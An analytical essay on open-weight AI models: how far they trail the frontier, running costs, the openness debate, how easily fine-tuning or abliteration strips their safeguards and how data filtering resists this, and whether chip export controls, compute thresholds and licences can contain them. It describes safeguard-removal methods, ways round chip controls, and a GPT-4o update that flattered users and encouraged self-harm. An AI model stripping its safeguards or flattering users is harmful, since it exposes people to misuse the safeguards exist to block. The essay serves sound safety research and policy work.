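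Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, performed very differently on different tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then placed it well below the frontier in cyber skills. It averaged 17 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason. This would make sense if the American models had refused to write attacks, because a model trained on their answers would then have had no attacks to learn from.

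Although Kimi K3 was behind the frontier, the two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Once a model can do serious damage, its distance from the frontier is a poor measure of its danger.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* gives a longer lag than Epoch AI's index. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), the report's figure is an Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year. That estimate seems to come from a 2025 study of models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip, which would explain the difference. The gap also varies by subject. Zhang reports that on one test of practical biological knowledge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model in August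 2025.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's overall estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's estimate for cyber skills fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 in mid-2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives that figure for GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months as America tightens its controls on chips and distillation. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026), however, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

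These figures all describe how long it took to match earlier models, so they are a poor guide to how soon others will match a sudden advance. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It declined to predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

### The price of running a model

Once a capability has spread, how much people use it depends on what it costs to run. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of about 13 a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, September 2026).

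When programmers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, they publish the corrected code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the correction to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, an attack would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two.

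The rate varies a lot between tasks, though. In Epoch AI's example, the cost per question of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that costs fell 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold a year for a harder one. At the slower rate, the $1,000 attack would still cost about $310 after one year and just under $100 after two.

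Open-weight models are often much cheaper to run than the closed models they match. AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later and did about as well on short cyber tasks. On the tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices.

These are the costs of using an existing model. The cost of training a model to last year's standard is also falling, though probably more slowly, while the cost of training the newest frontier model is rising every year.

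### What slows the spread

A developer needs an enormous number of chips to train its own frontier model. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's costs for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

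Data may be a weaker barrier than it once seemed. Pilz and colleagues cited a forecast that developers could run out of high-quality text by 2026, but better algorithms need less data, and distillation lets developers get training data from other companies' models. Records of how customers use a product are harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training directly on users' feedback. Developers of open-weight models get much less feedback, because people who run the models on their own machines don't have to send any data back.

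Training one model on tens of thousands of chips also takes rare engineering skill, but that skill is spreading. In November 2025, CAISI noted that more Chinese companies were building models at the open-weight frontier.

People who download or steal a finished model avoid all three problems, but they still need chips to run it. At one byte per weight, holding Inkling's weights in memory takes 13 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Most people would have to rent chips or use a smaller model. This delays them, though not by much, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

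The cost of running many copies of a model matters most for harms that need scale. AISI estimates that a thousand long simulated attacks would cost about $46,000 with GLM-5.2 and about $1,200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far. A government or a large company could afford far more copies than a criminal gang. That advantage matters less for a harm such as poisoning, because somebody who wants instructions for making a poison needs only one copy for an afternoon.

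### The case for and against openness

Developers could slow proliferation by sharing less, but this would have drawbacks, which Bostrom weighed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). One company can use an idea without taking it away from another, so open research spreads benefits sooner and more widely. It also lets outsiders see what developers are doing and makes it harder for one group to monopolise the technology. Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short term.

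Bostrom worried that openness would tighten the race when developers came close to very powerful AI. A company with a four-month lead can spend three months on safety tests and still release first. If publishing its methods cuts that lead to one month, the same tests put it two months behind. Bostrom thought sharing safety methods and goals looked good in both the short and the long term, whereas sharing code, science and perhaps information about capabilities could make the race more dangerous.

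This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because some safety methods, such as training a model to follow instructions, also make it more useful. The race has become close even though the leading companies publish little, so keeping methods secret now protects a lead of months at most.

The benefits of openness are easier to document than in 2017. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for openness, but a large company would have little reason to pay for either use. AISI, which warns about the risks of open weights, also depends on them for some of its safety research.

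People disagree more about whether openness helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the OpenAI breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument is strongest for organisations like Hugging Face, whose engineers can start using a new model the same day.

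Releasing a model adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable one, but developers who compare each release only with the previous one could still end up releasing a very dangerous model after a series of small steps. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose instead that how openly developers release a model should depend on evidence that it is safe to release. They acknowledge that developers have no common standard for deciding this.

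## Can safeguards survive in a model that anyone can alter?

No known safeguard in an open-weight model can withstand a determined person who holds the weights. Such a person can remove the model's refusals, which developers add late in training, for a few hundred dollars or less. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works much better, because an attacker then has to teach the model things it never learned. But researchers have shown this only in fairly small models, and the method fails when a user supplies the missing facts.

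### Why safety training comes off

The company behind a closed model can protect it with separate programs that check requests and answers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave these programs out, so only safeguards inside the weights have a chance of surviving. The usual safeguard of this kind is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals. This changes how the model responds but removes little of what it has learned.

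In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Without that part, models became much more willing to answer. Abliteration builds on this work.

Ordinary fine-tuning also removes refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Another group needed only about a hundred examples. Even harmless training data can weaken refusals, so a company may damage a model's safeguards without noticing when it adapts the model to answer questions about its products. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of the original model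 is weak evidence that its altered copies are safe.

A developer that discovers a flaw in an open-weight model after release cannot take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

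### Thousands of altered models

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 altered models in July 2026, counting those labelled "uncensored" or "heretic" as well as abliterated ones. The site's rules forbid models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader advertised it for offensive hacking, but similar models remain, and the company did not explain why it treated them differently.

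It is hard to say what the site should allow, because a model without refusals isn't made for any particular use. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says it turns a model into "an answering machine". The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thinks that is different from giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed.

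Some of these models can cause serious harm. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. Altered image models already cause widespread harm. According to Casper and colleagues, they have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

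### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, a property called tamper resistance. Two methods from 2024 became standard points of comparison. In one, known as TAR, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. In the other, circuit breaking, the developer trains the model to scramble the numbers it computes internally when it reads harmful text and to leave them unchanged otherwise.

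Researchers who propose such defences often report that the defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other people attack the same kinds of defences, the best last only several hundred steps. A step is one update of the weights, usually based on a small batch of examples. One reason the defences fail is that each prepares the model for a narrow range of attacks, and a real attacker can try others.

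In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against the same nine kinds of attack. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored the altered models from 0, for no harmful help, to 1, for specific and convincing help. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a test of general knowledge, since a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker.

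Every model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model without a defence, but even before any attack, the TAR model answered only about 18 per cent of the general knowledge questions correctly, against 45 per cent for the undefended one. Some of the loss came from failing to follow the answer format, but most came from wrong answers. Few people would choose to use a model that performs so much worse, so a developer has little reason to release one.

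The defences did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and with only 2 per cent harmful data. A defence called Booster cut one model's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the scores stayed at 0.82 or higher. Such defences might therefore protect a business that accidentally damages its model's safeguards, but they don't stop somebody who is trying to remove them. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion weights, though early experiments found models with 32 and 70 billion weights about as easy to alter.

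### Unlearning

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so an alternative is to remove that knowledge. In a method called RMU, developers train a finished model further so that its internal representation of texts on a forbidden subject resembles random noise, while trying to preserve its representation of everything else. If this works, the model answers questions on the subject as if it had never been trained on it.

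The knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove is easy to recover. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that researchers have broken the best unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten examples unrelated to the forbidden subject. Ten unrelated examples can't have taught a model virology, for instance, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights, hidden by unlearning.

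### Leaving the knowledge out

The most successful approach so far is to prevent the model from learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, one on ordinary data and the others on data filtered to remove texts on dangerous biology. A program first searched the documents for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". The stricter version of the filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the total. In the milder version, for the last part of the training data, a small classifier checked the suspicious documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

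The researchers gave the filtered models a public multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Anyone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46 per cent, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

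O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on biology texts of the kind they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

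Refusal training and unlearning leave the facts in the model's weights, and a few examples are enough to make the model use them again. Filtering the training data is harder to undo because the model has to learn the facts one by one. The attacker needs a large collection of texts that contain them, enough expertise to choose those texts, and many more training steps.

The extra training is still cheap. The longest attacks in the study took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, say that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether finding the training data would be a serious obstacle. Retraining a frontier-sized model would cost more.

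A newer experiment suggests that filtering could be more effective in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an article about farming could lose only a passage on disease. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it without harming knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

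In the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion weights, the filtered version had about as much medical ability as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead reduced the equivalent computing power by a factor of only about 30. Both factors grew with the size of the model. The filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, while its results in other subjects barely changed, apart from a slight loss in biology.

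The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the filtered model learned, and an attacker would not need 7,000 times the resources to restore that knowledge. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical texts, the filtered one needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU to catch up with an unfiltered model. That is a real improvement over RMU, but RMU was easy to break.

### When someone supplies the missing facts

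A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the model was given the abstract along with the question, it did well despite its filtered training data. Circuit breaking made the model bad at using such passages, so combining it with filtering protected the model better than either method alone. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

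The researchers also tried filling the gap by training the model on false biology, hoping that a model taught falsehoods would be harder to correct than one taught nothing on the subject. This failed, and training on the false documents often raised the model's score on the test, perhaps because the model became more familiar with the vocabulary.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if an attacker can easily find the right text, the model adds little, because the attacker could read it without help. This is true of a single fact in an abstract, but less convincing for a long project, where a model could search hundreds of papers, compare them and answer a novice's questions at each stage. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test.

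Some dangerous abilities are also much harder to filter out than others. Removing an entire field of science appears to work better than removing attitudes such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. It is still unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. Developers may not want to remove that knowledge. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

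### OpenAI's attack on its own model

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, its developer should find out before release what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill and at least $1 million to spend on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it to be as good as possible at hacking exercises and at biology, giving it a web browser for the biology.

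OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company wanted to know whether attackers could bring the model up to a level that OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

OpenAI answered no to both questions. For the first, Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High. The altered model was weaker than o3 at hacking. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. For the second question, they compared it with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but on most tests an existing open-weight model did about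 as well as the unaltered version. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities".

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models in the same way. On the other hand, most of the tests were questions about laboratory work rather than the work itself, and OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. Still, Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such fine-tuning attacks before release.

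The study also gives reason for caution about filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. Halving the data may not have been enough, since a model can still learn a fact from what remains. The stricter filters in *Deep Ignorance* might have worked better, but nobody has shown this in a model as capable as gpt-oss.

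OpenAI's method remains useful, but its result is out of date. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that by June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out eight months after o3. Shortly before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had already begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. An attacker with $1 million could therefore start today from a much stronger open-weight model, and might well reach the High level that gpt-oss did not reach. It would also be easier for a new model to pass OpenAI's second question, because its competitors would be stronger.

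### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

That second question is about marginal risk, which Zhang defines as how much a model adds to the risks already within people's reach. The idea is reasonable when people can already download equally dangerous models.

To apply the test, a developer has to decide which abilities count as already available. Wallace and colleagues gave some weight to closed models, since attackers can sometimes trick them into helping. They used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most that such tricks could achieve. But a company can fix a closed model or close an attacker's account. If open-weight developers treat everything a closed model can do as already available, they may give attackers permanent access to an ability that the closed model's owner could still have restricted.

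A more serious objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best available model gives a novice a 1 per cent chance of completing some dangerous project, and developers release a new model only if it raises that chance by no more than a twentieth. The first release raises it to 1.05 per cent, which seems negligible. After 48 such releases, the chance is over 10 per cent, even though every developer has passed the test.

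A fixed limit, such as the one in OpenAI's first question, would prevent this. The limit would have to hold even after a rival had released a model above it, when the argument from marginal risk would be most tempting. Developers also need to know when they have reached the limit. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A company with that doubt about a closed model can add safeguards later, but a company that publishes a model's weights has to judge the risk correctly before release.

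As a compromise, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, and let selected security partners work with it in the meantime. It then published the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models, with no end date. Two weeks may be enough to find and fix some software flaws, but many users will not have installed the fixes by then.

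A developer could also keep part of the network on its own servers, so that nobody else can run the complete model alone. Casper and colleagues suggest this as a stage before full release. Splitting the model slows it down, and attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part of a small model. Nobody knows how hard reconstruction would be for a frontier model.

### Developers who leave the safeguards out

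All these methods depend on a developer who wants to use them. They limit what other people can do with a careful developer's model, but a developer who wants a model that can design weapons will keep the dangerous texts in the training data and look for more.

Filtering could still spread among developers who are merely hurried, because it costs little and a company could share its filters without revealing how its models work. An indifferent developer might adopt them if a law or a large customer required it. At present few organisations can afford to train a frontier model from scratch, so if all of them filtered their data, an attacker would have no new unfiltered model to start from. But older unfiltered models would remain available, and as training gets cheaper, someone with the budget of the attacker in OpenAI's study could eventually train such a model from scratch on whatever data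 they liked.

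## Can governments keep unsafe developers from the chips and models they need?

For now, governments can make it very hard for most unsafe developers to train a frontier model from scratch, because training takes tens of thousands of scarce chips. They have far less power over someone who only wants to run or alter a model that another developer has published. Smugglers have also evaded the existing chip controls on a large scale, and those controls depend on a developer's country rather than on how careful the developer is.

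### Why governments start with chips

A government could try to restrict the data, methods or people that go into a dangerous model, but anyone can copy text and ideas, and engineers can move abroad. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, is a particularly effective place to intervene because "it is detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" (quoted in Gomes, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026).

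A data centre with 30,000 AI chips uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes, so it is hard to hide. A buyer can't get chips if every seller refuses, whereas a model file can be copied any number of times. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they ran can estimate the largest model the developer could have trained.

Very few companies make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that only a handful of suppliers provide the special memory the chips need and the machines that print their circuits. Five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

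These advantages mostly disappear once someone has trained the model. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government that waited until a dangerous model existed would have to watch every small cluster that could run it, and could hardly prove to other governments that it had deleted its own copies.

### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It tightened the rules in 2023, and in April 2025 extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The rules bind both American exporters and foreign resellers, though American prosecutors may struggle to reach the resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller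 does unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips.

Smuggling is the obvious way around the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. This figure combines two estimates. For the first, Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and press reports, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate has a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

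Other evidence points to a large trade. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

Prosecutors usually catch chip smuggling late. On 1 October 2026, police arrested the owner of a Californian server business accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026) describes this and similar cases, in which investigators worked out the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. Recovering the chips is less useful by then, because they may already have been used to train several models.

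Chinese companies can also get compute legally. They can generally rent chips in foreign data centres, and the American government has licensed direct sales. The government approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, who had wanted 3.4 million, according to House committee records released in November 2026 and reported in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If the average approved chip had three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, these licences would cover as much compute as Epoch AI's central estimate of all the compute smuggled up to the end of 2025.

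A control that a government can relax for commercial reasons is a poor basis for a safety guarantee. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the official in charge of export controls had pressed staff to approve sales faster. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them. It is unclear how many of the approved chips arrived.

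The controls still have an effect. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the normal price. It also expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, because the controls limit its access to foreign memory and manufacturing technology. Governments can probably withhold a few enormous chipmaking machines more easily than millions of chips, each small enough to fit in a suitcase.

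Even so, Chinese developers have trained models under these controls that match American ones from a few months earlier. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, concludes that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. That may be right, but the controls may still be slowing these developers, who might have caught up completely with unlimited chips. They also had help from smuggled and rented chips and from distillation. For safety, the more serious limitation is that a delay of some months does not permanently keep a capability from anyone.

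### Thresholds for reporting a training run

Governments can require developers to report large training runs or to take extra precautions with the resulting models. Such rules usually apply above a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have likely exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

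A developer who wants to avoid these rules can train a smaller model or fail to report a large one. Starting from a published model is even easier. Gomes points out that under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and removing a model's safeguards takes hardly any compute.

A fixed compute threshold also covers less each year, because better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, then after two years a developer just under the threshold can train a model that would initially have needed nine times as much compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, which would make the factor 100. It puts an 80 per cent chance on a yearly rate between twofold and fiftyfold, so the factor after two years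 could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 2,500.

Other estimates lie towards both ends of that range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models which found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a much higher rate.

The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to a regulator. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ operations today and an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. After two years, a developer with 100 days to train would need:

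| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations needed | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 290 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 8 |

At $3 per chip per hour, the training run would cost about $208 million today. If the compute needed for the same capability fell tenfold a year, matching it would cost $2.1 million after two years. To keep covering that capability, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to 10²⁴ operations and deal with far more developers. If the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, the regulator would have to watch single servers.

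The last row is probably too pessimistic. According to Epoch AI, some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison, a newer type of neural network needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type in a tiny run, but 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. A defector with a small cluster would then gain less than someone would expect from the average rate. Some of the measured progress also comes from distillation, which requires access to a stronger model.

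Toh and Jain suggest that a training run above a compute threshold should be enough to bring a model under the stricter rules, but that a smaller run should not exempt it. Regulators would also test models for dangerous skills. This is a better rule for developers who submit their models, but a hostile developer would not submit one, and its small training run would no longer attract attention.

Developers could also spread a large training run over many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on chips in three continents. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² operations, at the usual rate of six operations per weight per token. That is less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. INTELLECT-1 shows that the method works, but not that anyone could secretly train a frontier model that way.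 Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would produce, though he expects skilled adversaries might disguise it.

### Checking customers and locating chips

A developer without chips can rent them, so cloud companies could check who their customers are and what they do. American officials once proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models, but the rule never took effect. Avellar and Grunewald describe how such checks could work. A provider would search company records for hidden owners, ask whether the customer's business plausibly needs the computing it ordered, and let auditors examine how much computing the provider supplied.

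Providers must carry out these checks, which can stop a careless customer or an unskilled criminal. A better-prepared defector can rent through a shell company with a plausible business, split the order between several providers, or use a provider in a country without such rules. The checks don't cover someone who uses their own chips.

Checks on the chips themselves would let governments track them after a sale. Advanced chips already contain a secret key that lets them prove their identity. A trusted server would send a chip a message and time the reply. Light travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server.

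A slow reply proves much less, because internet traffic often takes a roundabout route. If the inspector allows 50 milliseconds to avoid false alarms, a chip in Beijing with a fast direct line could pass as one in Singapore. More servers near the chips would allow stricter time limits. A smuggler could also take over one of the servers. The method cannot find chips in a warehouse or on a ship, since a chip has to be running to reply.

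Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that location-checking software would cost less than $1 million to develop and that its servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run, a trivial sum for Nvidia. Nvidia is developing a version but describes it as opt-in, so smugglers probably wouldn't use it. The Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to have some form of location check, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

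Inspectors can also visit. Prosecutors accuse three men connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, of smuggling servers to China and replacing them with non-working replicas that carried the right labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the machines actually run.

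They also suggest that inspectors pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If an owner has diverted 10 per cent of its chips, 30 requests have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one diverted chip. If it has diverted only 1 per cent, the inspectors need about 300 requests for a 95 per cent chance. The inspectors would need a register of who owns which chip, and nobody has one. Smuggled chips that were never on the register would never be selected.

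The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, lacks the money and technology to do much of this itself. Avellar and Grunewald think even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not be enough. They would leave much of the checking to exporters and accredited private auditors.

### Licences for models

A government could also require a licence to train, export or release a model. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls this the first export control on model weights. But *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, points out that the rule exempted any model already "published". A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send weights to one foreign company, but not to release them to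 the whole world. The government withdrew the rule in May 2025 but kept the legal authority to make another.

The Commerce Department used that authority on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. According to Lawfare, the department was worried that users could get round the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

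This is the clearest case of what a government can do to a closed model. A single government letter made two frontier models unavailable worldwide, and Anthropic then made changes. The letter worked because Anthropic kept the weights on computers it controlled and had an address in the United States. The next day, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which no letter could have made unavailable worldwide once people had downloaded it.

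*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints". One obvious chokepoint is the developer, which needs chips for its next model. The United States could add a foreign developer to its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to it. In July 2026 the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). A government could also forbid companies in its jurisdiction to host a particular model. This would inconvenience businesses that rent computing power, but would not stop anyone who has a copy of the model and a machine to run it on.

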